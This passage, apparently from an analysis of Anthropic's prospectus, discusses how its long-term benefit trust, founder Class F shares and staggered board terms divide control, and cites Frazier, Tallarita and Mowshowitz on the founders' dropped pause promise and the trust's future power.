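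Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Relying on the founders could be called a similar gamble. Frazier (2026) discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita on 10 November in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Tallarita doubts that corporate governance can replace regulation in the long term, and the changes to the pause policy support his view. The founders dropped their promise to pause because they thought rivals would not stop, and giving the founders more votes doesn't change what rivals do.

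The balance of power will shift as founders leave. If the Class F share lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of their elected directors at once. The trust's share does not expire, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects that the trust would then run Anthropic. Its trustees by then may be people who have not yet been appointed, supervising executives who did not found the company or write its promises.
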